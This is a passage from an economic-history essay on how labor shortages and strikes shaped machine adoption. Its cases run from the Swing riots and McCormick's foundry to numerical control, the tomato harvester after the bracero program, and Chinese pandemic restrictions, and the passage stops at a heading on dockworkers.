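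The Lancashire loom-breaking of 1826 had even less visible effect. A financial crisis the previous winter had left many hand weavers without work. Over several days in April, crowds went from mill to mill in east Lancashire and smashed more than a thousand power looms. Soldiers shot several people dead at Chatterton. A thousand looms was about 7 percent of the 1820 total, and a smaller share by 1826. The number of power looms almost quadrupled between 1820 and 1829.

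Both this outbreak and the Luddite attacks came during slumps, and Hobsbawm thought the timing hurt the workers. Owners tended to bring in machines in good years, when displaced workers could find other work and few people protested. By the time a slump came, the mills had already recruited new workers to run the machines, and the hand workers could only attack from outside. Owners are also least likely to buy machines in a slump anyway, so a pause in buying after a riot is weak evidence that the riot caused it.

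### Naval recruitment and threshing machines

Threshing, which separates grain from its husk, was laborers' main winter work. They did it by beating the crop with a flail. The Scottish engineer Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, but at first it was expensive and unreliable, and farmers outside northern England mostly ignored it. Britain then fought France for 22 years, and at the peak the armed forces held 10 to 14 percent of its adult male labor force. An 1812 survey of Dorset found many new threshing machines and reported that "the principal inducement for using them is a scarcity of labourers".

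Dorset was typical, judging by the results of *Fighting for Growth* mentioned earlier. Hans-Joachim Voth, Bruno Caprettini and Alex Trew divided England and Wales into cells of 120 square kilometers and kept 2,603 rural ones. They measured recruitment using the birthplaces of about 15,000 soldiers and 30,000 sailors. They measured machine adoption mainly using newspaper advertisements for farms, which listed the machines that came with the farm. They counted 3,878 machines that replaced hand work, such as threshers and horse rakes, and 997 that did not, such as turnip cutters.

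Before adjustments, areas with one standard deviation more recruitment (a typical difference between areas) had 0.2 standard deviations more labor-saving machines. Adjusting for population, farm advertisements, soil and other local conditions shrinks the estimate by more than two-thirds, though it remains statistically significant.

Recruiters may have gone to places that differed in other ways, so the study also looks at 886 cells within 15 kilometers of the coast. Large warships needed about 15 meters of water to anchor and send boats ashore to seize men. In these cells, the navy took more men where deep water was closer, but the army did not, and deep water did not predict where commercial ports were. In Norfolk, for example, the district of Smithdon lay 2.4 kilometers from deep water, lost men to the navy and had 14 labor-saving machines, while Clackclose, a similar district 39 kilometers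 from deep water, had 7.

Across the coastal cells, one standard deviation more naval recruitment raised the number of labor-saving machines by 0.57 to 0.92 standard deviations, with no clear effect on other machines. In *Where have all the workers gone?*, Caprettini reports that doubling recruitment led to one extra machine, when the average coastal cell had only 1.4.

The direction of this effect is more believable than its size. The coastal estimates are more than ten times the ordinary estimate for naval recruitment. The study attributes the gap largely to poor records, since its sample has surviving muster rolls for only a third of ships and usable birthplaces for about 30 percent of the sailors. That could be right, but it is a large gap for poor records to explain, and the margins of error are wide. The abstract of the 2026 version says only that the evidence "suggests" a causal link.

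Farmers short of labor also needed mechanics to repair the machines and credit to buy them. The link between recruitment and machines was strong where at least two boys had trained as mechanics before the war, and close to zero elsewhere once the study adjusted for local conditions. The link was also stronger near country banks.

### The Swing riots

Wartime labor shortages had helped to bring in the threshing machine, but after the men came home in 1815 it competed with a surplus of workers. A witness from Burnham in Buckinghamshire told an official inquiry in 1832 that the machine could thresh in two months what had taken the men ten, and that farmers had "instantly" employed fewer hands. He also said that wages had not changed at all, so wage records alone would not show the fall in employment.

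In August 1830, laborers in Kent began to break threshing machines. Over the next two years the unrest grew to more than 3,000 incidents, including arson, in 45 counties. Many of the threatening letters were signed "Captain Swing", an invented name. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested how much the machines contributed to the unrest. They searched newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 and farm surveys for mentions of threshing machines, then compared 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 percent in those with one. After adjustments, each recorded machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

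Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the machines' effect on rioting. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early machines could profitably thresh only wheat, and British farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Parishes entirely on clay had about half as many machines as parishes with no clay. They also had fewer Swing riots, though they had not been calmer before 1830. By this estimate, each extra machine led to between 6.4 and 6.6 more riots.

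That figure is easy to misread because the newspaper advertisements missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes had ever appeared in the advertisements. If the advertisements caught about one machine in nine, the effect per machine would be closer to 0.7 riots, which is still large.

Workers with somewhere else to go rioted less. The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in the half of parishes nearer to a manufacturing town. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which laborers used to keep a cow or some sheep. (Caprettini and Voth treat both comparisons as suggestive.)

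### What farmers did after 1830

The rioters may have succeeded where the Luddites failed. Hobsbawm wrote that their machine-breaking was apparently "the most effective of all". He claimed, without giving figures, that threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale", although the rioters soon lost their raises.

The magistrates' clerk reported that farmers around Hindon in Wiltshire were putting out threshing machines the crowds had missed so that they would be destroyed. So many magistrates advised farmers to stop using the machines that Lord Melbourne, the home secretary, had to remind magistrates that the law protected machines like any other property.

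Fear explains some of this, but the machines may not have saved these farmers much. English parishes supported their poor out of a local tax, and farmers paid much of it. A farmer who dismissed his threshers in November could end up helping to feed them until spring. The radical journalist William Cobbett had defended machinery against the Luddites in 1816. By 1831, as Griffin recounts, he thought that threshing machines didn't pay and that the parish might as well have its idle men thresh. If he was right, cheap labor could have kept farmers from using the machines even without a riot. Hobsbawm admitted that he could not separate what the laborers achieved from what their employers partly wanted anyway.

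Any delay was temporary. *Fighting for Growth* describes how threshing machines spread widely over the following half century and replaced the flail, and manufacturers entered steam-powered ones in agricultural competitions from 1841. But the machine counts in both studies stop in 1830, so they cannot show whether farmers in parishes that had rioted waited longer than their neighbors. Without later counts, the claim that the Swing riots held back the threshing machine rests mostly on Hobsbawm's judgment.

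### Swedish strikes after electrification

Swedish workers in the early twentieth century also protested after a new technology arrived, but seldom against the technology itself. In their study of electrification, Molinder and colleagues could identify only two strikes that might have aimed to block a new technology. Strikes, mostly over higher pay, increased as more work became available. In the newly electrified parishes, the labor force grew by about 11 percent, while agriculture's share of the population fell by 2.3 percentage points.

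The 11 percent rise in strikes is modest in absolute terms. Because most parishes had no strikes, the study calculates the percentage on one plus the number of strikes. From the average of about 0.3 strikes per parish, that is roughly one extra strike for every seven parishes over four years.

Nearly all the increase was in parishes that already had a lot of industry, where employers would have found it harder to replace strikers. Electricity also let firms install more expensive machinery, which made a stoppage cost more, as in the hold-up problem.

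On Swedish farms, however, the study found no significant rise in strikes, even though laborers there had much the same grievance as the English laborers of 1830. An electric motor that could run a threshing machine cost less than an unskilled laborer earned in a year, and on a large farm that still threshed by hand it could replace a lot of hired labor. But farm laborers had no lasting national union until 1918, and striking gave them little leverage over a farmer who would soon no longer need them.

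## Machine tools and the claim that employers pay for control

Fairbairn's riveter and the self-acting mule were developed in response to strikes, but they were also good machines. Marx saw such machines as weapons against strikers. Some later writers go further and argue that employers will choose a worse or more expensive machine because it weakens organized workers.

This claim is hard to test. If a firm replaces the $58,000 union worker of the earlier example with a machine that costs $61,000 a year, it seems to be paying $3,000 a year for control. But a 2 percent yearly chance of the $160,000 stoppage raises the worker's expected cost to $61,200, which makes the machine cheaper. Evidence for the claim must therefore show that the firm expected to lose money even after counting the strikes and raises it would avoid, not just that the machine made each part more expensively.

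### McCormick's molding machines

The best-known example comes from the McCormick reaper works in Chicago, where skilled molders made the sand molds for the iron parts of every machine the company sold. Workers there went on strike in April 1885. Albert Parsons interviewed a striker from the foundry for *Victory in the McCormicks Strike*, his report that month in the radical newspaper *The Alarm*. The striker named "persecution" as the main cause of the strike in the foundry.

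Around this time Cyrus McCormick II installed pneumatic molding machines, which were largely untested and cost about $500,000. Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) made the episode famous, using research by the historian Robert Ozanne. McCormick wanted the machines to "weed out the bad element among the men", by which he meant the skilled workers who had organized the molders' union. Unskilled laborers ran the machines and made worse castings at a higher cost than before. The company abandoned the machines after three years, by which time it had destroyed the union. If the machines had no resale value, the purchase price alone came to about $167,000 per year of use.

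Michael Schaack, a Chicago police captain who opposed the strikers, gave a different account. In his history of the period, which Anarchy Archives reproduces, he wrote that ordinary laborers made far more molds a day once they had learned to use the machines. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, since a machine can make many molds that produce bad castings.

A bigger difficulty is that McCormick could not have known how the machines would turn out. Molding machines did eventually work. *Banishing Skill from the Foundry* (Kennedy 1911) describes molders who scoffed at them and then watched unskilled laborers take over their most difficult jobs, which were usually the most profitable ones to mechanize. McCormick may have bought too early, and the failure of his machines does not show that he knew they were bad.

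Machines were not the only cause of the union's defeat. Klancher, in *The Haymarket Affair*, recounts that the company locked out the union in February 1886 and hired non-union workers. That May, police used brutal tactics to protect those workers from strikers, which led to the protest meeting at Haymarket Square where a bomb killed seven policemen. According to the Encyclopedia of Chicago, the company had no labor trouble during the Pullman strike a few years later.

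The machines probably mattered most during the lockout, because a company can lock out its molders only if somebody else can make the castings. Even a poor machine might be worth a lot for a few months if it let other workers do that. This is the most plausible version of Winner's story, but it makes the purchase look like insurance against a stoppage, which is an ordinary business cost.

### Two ways to automate a machine tool

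A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, cuts metal into parts. After the Second World War, engineers developed two ways to automate these tools. In numerical control, a programmer uses a drawing to encode the cutting tool's path as numbers on a tape, which guides the machine. In record-playback, a machinist makes the first part by hand while the machine records the movements, and the machine then repeats them. A programmer can work in an office, but record-playback needs a skilled machinist on the shop floor every time the firm introduces a new part.

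David Noble, in *Forces of Production* (1984, reissued in 2011), argued that managers chose numerical control largely for the control it gave them. His main case is General Electric. In January 1946 about 15,000 of its workers in Schenectady, New York, joined a national strike, and in March the company settled for a raise of 18.5 cents an hour. A GE vice president, Lemuel Boulware, reportedly told managers that this must never happen again. By 1947 two engineers at the plant, Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, had built a record-playback system. It was accurate to a thousandth of an inch, as good as the template-copying machines then on sale, but GE sold only one full system.

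Noble interviewed the engineers about thirty years later. Orrin Livingston recalled that managers liked numerical control because they could write down what they wanted and have someone do it, without having to argue. Earl Troup said that record-playback left the machinist in charge of speeds and output, and asked why management shouldn't have that control. These are old memories, but the men had little reason to invent them, so the interviews are decent evidence that managers wanted control.

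They are much weaker evidence that managers would pay extra for control. Another engineer, John Dutcher, had designed an automatic grinder for Bethlehem Steel, which complained that its operators would finish only, say, eight steel rolls a day. Bethlehem wanted control of the machine to get more rolls. In a 1984 interview with Multinational Monitor, Noble found it telling that direct labor was about 10 percent of the cost of metalworking but attracted 80 percent of the engineering effort to cut costs. But a machinist who slows down an expensive lathe also leaves the lathe underused, so a firm can save more than his wages by taking control of the pace.

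The strike also fits Noble's argument less well than it first appears to. The system that depended on machinists was developed at the same embittered plant, and its promoters advertised it as a way to reduce the number of machinists needed. Holmes's boss called it a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists".

One visiting engineer summed up the objection to record-playback as "Do what I say, not what I do". Noble says the remark could mean either that managers wanted workers to obey or that they wanted a machine that could do things no machinist could.

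### What the Air Force wanted

Noble's critics have a good case on the second meaning. Record-playback copied any error in the original template or movement, and the machine's own control errors entered twice, once in recording and once in playback. The method could not improve much on what a person could do, although an editor could cut pauses out of the tape and GE hoped to replay it faster. Aircraft designers wanted more than that, including large, light parts cut whole from metal plate instead of riveted together. ASME's *VAULT // 1958*, an engineering article from that year, credits such work with much of the growth in computer control.

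The Air Force financed the development of numerical control at MIT. Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design* puts the military's development spending at $62 million. Record-playback had no comparable sponsor, and by 1950 Holmes's project had run out of money.

Yet the Air Force's first monitor at MIT, Thomas Edwards, preferred record-playback. In 1951 Lockheed needed a milling machine that could move in five directions at once, which critics said record-playback could not handle. Edwards judged numerical control unready and recommended a record-playback machine that would follow templates. It was GE's only sale of the system. The machine's owners soon converted it to run on computer-made tapes, so the critics may have been right in the end, but in 1951 an experienced engineer who knew both systems thought record-playback was the better choice for the job.

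Military money also makes it hard to tell how much employers were willing to pay for control. The Air Force subsidized numerical control machines at GE's engine plant, and many aircraft contracts covered the contractor's costs and added a fee. Buying an expensive machine with government money does not show that a firm values control highly.

Two details in Noble's book also favor a technical or military explanation. Record-playback remained the standard method for industrial robots for decades, so managers did not reject it everywhere. And by 1972, 90 percent of Japanese numerically controlled machines used a simpler and cheaper design than American ones. American makers had followed the precedent of MIT and the Air Force, which suggests military requirements made their machines needlessly expensive, regardless of what the unions did.

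In an exchange in the *New York Review of Books*, B. Kuttner and James Fallows questioned how far Noble's cases apply to other firms. Kuttner, the president of a tool-and-die company, wrote that aerospace plants had fewer than 10 percent of the numerical control machines in use, and that most were in small job shops, where in his experience programming gave the machinist more skilled work. He made his living from computerized tooling, so he was hardly neutral. Fallows, who had reviewed the book, admired its history but was much less persuaded that automation almost inevitably takes skill away from workers.

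### Strikes and self-management at Lynn

Noble's fullest evidence about daily work comes from GE's aircraft engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts. GE put operators of numerically controlled lathes two pay grades below operators of ordinary lathes, reasoning that the tape did the skilled part. The operators disagreed, because they still had to watch for worn tools, uneven castings and mistakes in new tapes.

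In October 1964 they discovered that two of them were secretly getting the higher rate, and they walked out for a week. The whole plant struck the following January, for 28 days. GE offered the higher grade if the union would accept new layoff and transfer rules that would have stopped senior workers from other areas from taking these jobs during layoffs. The union agreed only to discuss the rules but still got the higher grade, and its members later voted the rules down.

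That offer is the closest the case comes to an employer paying for control, since GE would pay two grades more in return for a greater say over who ran the machines. But its stated reason was again cost, as it said turnover wasted the money it spent on training.

The lathes still performed badly after pay was settled. Operators could override the tape to change the machine's speed, and they used this to make good parts and to hold down output. Managers thought about locking the overrides but never did, because the machines produced scrap without them. Machinists kept a good deal of control, though in Noble's account managers had bought the machines to take it away.

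In 1968 GE tried the opposite approach with its Pilot Program, in which 21 operators worked seven lathes without a foreman and received a 10 percent bonus. They prepared the machines, corrected tapes, did minor maintenance and largely ran the area themselves. By 1974 the foremen were back, and in 1975 GE ended the program. Output and quality then fell, according to Noble, who concluded that GE had knowingly sacrificed profitable production to keep its authority.

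The evidence does not support such a strong conclusion. GE never gave the union its starting figures for scrap and idle machines, so outsiders could not measure the gains, and Noble says only that he believes the program was profitable. The union also wanted to make the higher pay permanent and extend the program to other areas. By one union official's estimate, the operators' grade was central for 20 to 40 percent of the workers. A 10 percent raise for all of them would have added very roughly 2 to 4 percent to the plant's wage bill. GE could have ended a profitable experiment because it feared the cost of the precedent.

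Managers may also have been protecting themselves. Noble compares Lynn with a General Foods plant in Topeka, where self-managing teams cut unit costs by 5 percent and saved about $1 million a year before the company ended the experiment. *Business Week* reported that some managers and staff had felt threatened because the workers performed almost too well. If that is why the experiment ended, managers were keeping their own jobs at the owners' expense, and the owners were not paying for control over labor.

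### Union plants and programmable tools

If employers bought these machines mainly to weaken unions, union plants should have had more of them than similar non-union plants. *Do Unions Influence the Diffusion of Technology?* (Keefe, 1991) tested this with a 1983 survey of American plants that made nonelectrical machinery. Union plants were more likely to use advanced manufacturing technologies, but they were also larger and more likely to run shifts. After accounting for those differences, Keefe found no direct effect of unions on the use of any of the seven technologies in the survey.

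This fits a cost explanation well, because an expensive machine pays for itself sooner if it runs at night, and Lynn's managers used shifts for that reason. But it is not conclusive. Some plants may have added shifts because they had bought the machines, in which case adjusting for shifts could hide part of a real union effect. Unions might also have encouraged some purchases and deterred others through hold-up, leaving the average effect near zero. A survey of one year cannot show which plants bought first.

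*Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) compares industries by how many of their tools could be computerized. Between 1970 and 2010, the more exposed industries raised their productivity and cut production jobs. So computerized tools were, on the whole, no worse than conventional ones over those decades, though this doesn't settle whether numerical control was the better choice in 1950. The paper also finds that union members were shielded from the job losses, so if employers bought the tools to get rid of organized machinists, the jobs they cut mostly belonged to other workers.

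### How to tell control from cost

The most convincing evidence would be a calculation made before the purchase. It would settle the case if the manager had allowed for likely strikes and raises, found that the machine that weakened the union was more expensive, and bought it anyway. McCormick's remark about the "bad element" gives a motive but no cost comparison. At Lynn, managers moved simple parts onto numerical control without carefully checking whether ordinary machines would make them for less. That suggests they wanted control, but it could equally reflect the subsidy or enthusiasm for new equipment.

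Comparing plants could help distinguish these explanations. Suppose one company makes the same parts in a union plant and a non-union plant, with the same subsidies. If managers choose machines by cost, their choice should depend on the part's complexity and the number needed, after adjusting for strike risk and differences in pay. The pay adjustment matters because higher wages can make even an inefficient machine worth buying. If, after these adjustments, only the union plant gets the expensive machine for parts that an ordinary lathe makes more cheaply, control is the better explanation. If both plants get it, managers may want control over all machinists, unionized or not, or may just like the machine.

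Evidence of what employers did after a union lost would also help. An employer who bought a bad machine only to break a union has no reason to keep it afterward, unless he thinks the workers will organize again. Schaack dated McCormick's machines to the spring of 1885, so three years of use would have lasted until about 1888. If the lockout of 1886 finished the molders' union, McCormick kept making worse castings at a higher cost for roughly two years after he had won.

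## Farm work after the bracero program, and other sudden shortages

If a grower buys a machine after the government stops admitting his pickers, he most likely wants to get the crop picked, since he has no union to break. Such shortages can therefore show how much automation comes from labor scarcity alone, as naval recruitment did for threshing machines. The best-documented one hit American farms at the end of 1964.

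From 1942, a series of agreements between the United States and Mexico let American employers hire Mexican workers, known as braceros, for a season. After the war nearly all of them worked on farms, on contracts of six weeks to six months. President Kennedy believed they held down the pay of American farm workers. As Clemens, Lewis and Postel recount in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (2017), his administration made braceros much more expensive to hire in 1962, and the Johnson administration ended the program on December 31, 1964. About 460,000 braceros came in 1956, about 200,000 in 1964, and about 20,000 in 1965.

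### The tomato harvester

Picking tomatoes employed more braceros than any other job. Pickers filled wooden boxes that held about 50 pounds, and according to Miyao and Hartsough (2010) they commonly went through a field several times as the fruit ripened. A machine that cuts down the whole plant can harvest a field only once, so the tomatoes must ripen all at once. They must also survive rough handling.

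Jack Hanna, a plant researcher at the University of California, Davis, started breeding a tomato that a machine could harvest in 1942. UC Davis' *Tomato industry saviors* describes how the engineer Coby Lorenzen joined him in 1949 to develop the harvester, which did not have a working vine separator until the late 1950s. A commercial version was on sale by 1961. The two men did nearly all of this work while growers could still hire braceros, so the end of the program cannot explain why the harvester was invented, though it may explain why growers adopted it.

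The table combines figures from de la Peña (2013), the California Department of Food and Agriculture's *Processing Tomato Production*, and *Contradictory Impacts* (2021), The Henry Ford museum's history of the machine.

| | Harvesters in California | Share of the crop picked by machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 25 | 0.5% |
| 1963 | About 60 | About 1% |
| 1964 | No figure | 3% |
| 1965 | 250 | 20% |
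| 1966 | 512 | 70% |
| 1968 | More than 1,450 | 95% |
| 1970 | No figure | 99.9% |

Growers had some warning, since braceros became more expensive in 1962, but most did not switch to machines until the workers were gone. USDA's *California Processing Tomatoes, 1920-2006* (2007) shows that tomato output fell by 18 percent in 1965, the first harvest without the program, while the price growers received rose by 40 percent. By 1966 the crop was larger than in 1964.

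The jump in 1966 looks a little too large. Combined with the USDA acreage, the table implies that each machine picked about 98 acres in 1965 and about 222 in 1966, but the state agriculture department puts a harvester's capacity at roughly 100 acres a season. Growers may have run the machines very hard that year, or one of the counts may be wrong, but the overall change was clearly fast.

The early tomato harvesters cut harvest work from 5.3 hours per ton to 2.9, so more than half of the labor remained. At 20 tons an acre, a grower with 100 acres saved about 4,800 hours a season. A grower with 20 acres saved 960 hours and needed the same machine, which helps explain why the number of tomato farmers had fallen by 82 percent by 1971.

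To check whether the shortage drove the purchases, Clemens and colleagues compared California with Ohio, the only other state for which they knew of yearly figures. Ohio had hardly any braceros to lose and no comparable jump in machine picking. But the California agriculture department points out that Midwestern growers mostly had small fields, where the harvester was often unprofitable. Ohio's growers might not have bought the machine in 1965 even if they had lost workers, so the timing within California is better evidence.

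Filipino and Mexican grape pickers went on strike around Delano, California, in 1965, and the United Farm Workers union grew out of that strike. Growers who bought tomato harvesters for the 1966 season may have been responding to the strike as well as to the loss of the braceros. The strike can't explain much of the rise from 3 to 20 percent in 1965, though, because growers needed those machines ready for that year's harvest.

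### The missing wage gain

Supporters of ending the bracero program expected American farm workers to benefit. Farm wages rose in 1965, and Secretary of Labor Willard Wirtz soon cited the increase as evidence that workers had benefited. But farm wages rose nationwide, including in states that had never had braceros.

Clemens and colleagues used government archives to find how many braceros each state had employed. In six states (Arkansas, Arizona, California, New Mexico, South Dakota and Texas), braceros made up more than 20 percent of seasonal farm labor in 1955, and about a third on average. They made up a few percent in some other states and none in the rest. If losing braceros raised wages, pay should have risen faster in the six states than elsewhere.

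After the bracero program ended in 1964, farm wages followed similar paths in the high-bracero and low-bracero states, and in both groups they rose more slowly than in states with no braceros. Few American workers took the vacant jobs. Their employment rose slightly in the six states between 1964 and 1966, but it also rose in the states without braceros.

A null result can mean only that the data are too noisy to show an effect, so it matters which effects the study could rule out. If farms do not change their equipment, methods or crops, the economists' model predicts that wages rise by about 0.4 percent for each percentage point of the workforce that leaves, or 12 percent in a state that lost 30 percent of its seasonal workers. If farms can buy more of the equipment they already use, but cannot change methods or crops, the predicted rise in that state is 3 percent. The data are inconsistent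 with both predictions. The version Clemens and colleagues published in 2018 keeps this conclusion.

Unauthorized workers do not seem to have filled the gap. Mexican records show that nearly all the braceros who left in 1964 returned to Mexico, and U.S. Border Patrol arrests barely rose for several years. A wage floor could not have hidden the effect either, because the federal minimum wage did not yet cover farm workers.

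Farms probably responded to the shortage by switching to machines rather than raising pay much. If a machine costs $56,000 a year, a shortage can push pay up to about $56,000, but beyond that farms buy machines instead of bidding for workers. Where some farms already use the machine and others still work by hand, pay must already be close to that amount, so when workers leave, more farms switch and the wage hardly moves. The earlier example, in which the market wage climbed to $58,000, needs correcting for the same reason. One firm can face that wage, but it will not last long if every employer in the market can get the machine for $56,000.

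Farmers could buy machines for tomatoes, cotton and sugar beets. They had nothing comparable for asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery or cucumbers, so output of all five fell in the states that had relied on braceros, relative to other states, and stayed down. Tomato and cotton output dipped only briefly. Sugar beet output fell further and for longer, because the machines for thinning and weeding beets worked well only with newer kinds of seed. Citrus fits this pattern less well, because its relative decline began after 1962.

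The evidence on machines is weaker than the evidence on wages. Farmers picked 78 percent of upland cotton by machine in 1964, up from 8 percent in 1950, so most of the shift to machines happened while braceros were still available. The state figures for sugar beets cover only one year after the program ended. The evidence therefore depends heavily on tomatoes, and Clemens and colleagues acknowledge that their results on machines and crops do not rule out other explanations for the missing wage gain.

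### Patents for the crops that lost workers

Comparing states can show where farmers adopted machines, but it is a poor way to find out whether the shortage also led to new machines, because an inventor in Illinois can design a machine for California. *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (San 2021) compares crops instead.

Foreign workers' share of seasonal labor in 1964 ranged from 2 percent in tobacco to 55 percent in lettuce. San took 16 crops and searched the full text of American patents for harvesting and mowing equipment, assigning each patent to the first crop it mentioned. That gave 2,563 patents between 1948 and 1985. In simplified form, the model is:

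log(expected patents) = effect × foreign share × (1 after the program ended, 0 before) + crop effect + year effect

Each additional percentage point in a crop's share of foreign labor was associated with 3.3 percent more patents per year after the program ended. Because the effect compounds, patents for a crop with a share 20 points higher than another's would have risen about 92 percent relative to the other's. The average crop had only about four such patents a year before 1965, so even a large percentage increase meant few additional patents. Patenting barely changed for crops with few foreign workers, so inventors do not seem to have simply moved from one crop to another.

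After the bracero program ended, patents for the more affected crops rose almost at once relative to those for less affected crops, and the gap peaked three or four years later. Inventors can't usually work that fast, and San suggests that some of them had nearly finished designs and needed only a small added incentive to complete them. But the gap lasted 15 to 20 years, which looks more like new invention.

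The effect was also strongest for the tasks that used the most labor. It was 3.1 percent per point for harvesting, which took about half of the working hours on these crops. It was 0.9 percent and borderline significant for cultivating, which took about a quarter, and slightly negative but indistinguishable from zero for working the soil. San used hours as a stand-in because readers can rarely tell from a patent whether the invention saves labor. The words "labor," "work" and "job" never appear in a 1973 patent for a grape harvester, for example.

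These results fit Acemoglu's condition that scarcity encourages technology that replaces workers. Sixteen crops is a small sample, though, and the crops that relied on braceros might have seen more invention anyway, although San found no sign of this before 1965. When San predicted each crop's share of foreign labor from its distance from Mexico and from where people of Mexican origin lived in 1940, the estimated effects were 3.0 to 4.9 percent.

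These checks do not rule out that labor conflict led to some of the patents of the 1970s, which may have happened if unions later organized in the same crops that lost braceros. Lettuce was the crop most dependent on foreign labor, and lettuce workers in California's Salinas Valley held a very large strike in 1970. This objection applies much less to the rise in patents in the first few years after the program ended.

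After the bracero program ended, farmland values in states that had used braceros fell in the counties that grew the most affected crops, relative to other counties, and had not recovered by 1982. New machines made up for only part of the growers' losses, which is presumably why they had fought to keep the program.

### The Mississippi flood of 1927

Planters in the Mississippi Delta had been even keener to keep their workers. They grew cotton with Black laborers and sharecroppers, whom they kept partly through laws against hiring another planter's workers and partly through violence and offers of protection from it. In 1927 the river broke its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. Relief camps held 45 percent of the Black population of the flooded areas in the three worst-hit states. Local planters in effect ran the camps, where guards forced people to work and beat those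 who tried to leave. Many families went north as soon as they could.

*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) follows 163 counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee from 1900 to 1970, comparing flooded counties with others in the same state that had similar histories. Between 1920 and 1930, the Black share of the population fell by 14 percent in flooded counties relative to the others, and it did not recover.

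Farms in the flooded counties mechanized slowly. Their equipment had regained its pre-flood relative value by 1930 and was well above it by 1940, and the gap kept growing. The estimates imply only 0.04 extra tractors per farm in 1940, but 0.62 in 1970. One reason for the delay is that tractors could plow and plant, but there was not yet a practical machine for picking cotton. Planters often kept families on all year because they needed them for the harvest, so a tractor saved them little in the spring.

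The flooded counties pulled further ahead of other counties over time, which suggests that planters were not just replacing the old equipment wrecked by the flood with newer models. Replacement alone should have produced a burst of investment that other counties later matched. Counties near other large Southern rivers, which had looked similar before 1927 but did not flood, show no such change. The figures for the 1950s and 1960s are weaker evidence of the flood's effects, because so much else was happening in the South by then.

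Total population hardly changed, because white residents moved in as Black residents left, so this may not have been a shortage of people. The planters lost workers who earned less than they could have earned elsewhere, which is the reverse of a worker rent. The flood made it easier for workers to leave, and that put them in a better position to bargain. Nobody struck, but the case has as much to do with bargaining power as with scarcity. As with the braceros, owners did not profit from the change. Land values did not jump after the flood, as they would have if buyers had expected machines to make the plantations more profitable.

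### Aging workforces and new immigrants

Aging reduces the supply of workers more slowly and predictably than a flood does. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, argue that it leads firms to automate because middle-aged workers do most of the manual work in factories, and an aging country has fewer of them. In their early estimates comparing countries from 1993 to 2014, a rise of 10 percentage points in the ratio of older to middle-aged workers was associated with about 0.9 more industrial robots per thousand manufacturing workers, compared with an average increase of 3 per thousand over the period.

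The comparison between countries would not be very convincing alone, because countries that age quickly differ from others in many ways, including their unions and the kinds of goods they make. But Acemoglu and Restrepo also found more robot-related activity in the American local labor markets that were aging faster. Those places share national laws and much else, which rules out some other explanations. Aging was associated with both buying and inventing more automation technology.

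If scarcity encourages automation, a sudden supply of workers should discourage it. Alexander Danzer and co-authors (2024) tested this in Germany, where a government policy decided where certain immigrants would live. The policy matters because immigrants who choose for themselves tend to go where jobs are plentiful, and the amount of invention in those places may differ for other reasons. According to Jiang and Li's summary in *COVID-19, Migrants, and Automation in China*, more low-skilled workers led to fewer automation patents. This is consistent with the bracero finding on invention, but with labor supply rising instead of falling, in another country and mostly another industry.

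### China's travel restrictions

Jiang and Li studied a labor shortage in China that arose because pandemic restrictions kept workers from reaching their jobs. Chinese factories depend on people from the countryside who work far from home. Between 2020 and 2022, local governments closed off neighborhoods and whole cities with little warning, and workers needed a green code on a phone app to enter a workplace or board a train. In a national survey, the share of people who had worked away from their hometown in the past year fell from 26.7 percent in 2018 to 12.2 percent in 2020.

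The two economists compared about 2,200 counties by their share of migrants in 2015. After 2020, robot patents grew faster in counties with more migrants. A migrant share one standard deviation higher was associated with about 4 percent more robot patents and no change in other patents. The gap was modest in 2021, widened in 2022 and lasted after the restrictions ended.

Jiang and Li interpret automation here as "a hedge against operational risk." A lockdown affects the firm's decision to automate in the same way as a strike, except that the firm has nobody to negotiate a settlement with.

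The study's results fit a simple labor shortage better than they fit the idea that firms were insuring against sudden closures. Robot patents rose only in counties where most adults already had jobs, and not where factories could have hired local people instead. If firms were mainly insuring against closures, those in the other counties should have wanted robots too, because a closed neighborhood also keeps local workers at home, although they don't have to cross a provincial border to reach the factory. The study has no separate measure of how unpredictable the restrictions were in each county, so it can't really settle which explanation is right.

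It is also unclear how many workers the factories lost. The survey suggests that the number of migrants fell by more than half, but the official count fell by 5.17 million in 2020, or less than 2 percent. The two use different definitions, and the official decline would not include someone who still had a job away from home but could not reach it for months.

As for adoption, robot installations in China nearly doubled between 2019 and 2022, but that is a national total in a country whose government was promoting robots anyway. Jiang and Li found that local governments in migrant-heavy counties did not start to mention automation more often in their annual reports, which is some reassurance about the patents. (They also cite the bracero study as a case where a sudden shortage did not lead to new technology on farms, which gets its findings on tomatoes and cotton backwards.)

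### Immigration enforcement since 2025

Stricter immigration enforcement in the United States has put American growers at risk of another sudden labor shortage. Like a Chinese lockdown, a raid can remove workers with little warning, whereas growers in 1964 knew when the bracero program would end. Growers today can also hire through the H-2A visa for seasonal farm workers, which has no annual limit. Most growers had no such alternative in 1965. Growers who can replace lost workers this way have less reason to buy machines, though they must pay for the workers' housing and travel.

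If the bracero pattern holds, machine purchases should rise first in crops where some farms already use a machine and others still work by hand. Growers of other crops would plant less, and inventors would file patents for machines that might take years to reach a field. Demonstrations of picking robots and fundraising to build them are evidence of invention, while machine sales and the share of each crop picked by machine would show adoption. Machines picked 3 percent of California's tomatoes three years after the harvester went on sale.

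## Dockworkers, containers and automated cranes

American dock employers usually have to settle with a union before buying machines, whereas a tomato grower in 1965 could buy a harvester without asking anybody. The union also has the power to stop much of the trade that moves through ports. Containers passing through coastal ports held about 40 percent of the country's trade in 2020, according to *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. Dock employers and unions have bargained over machines since 1960.

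### From the sling to the container

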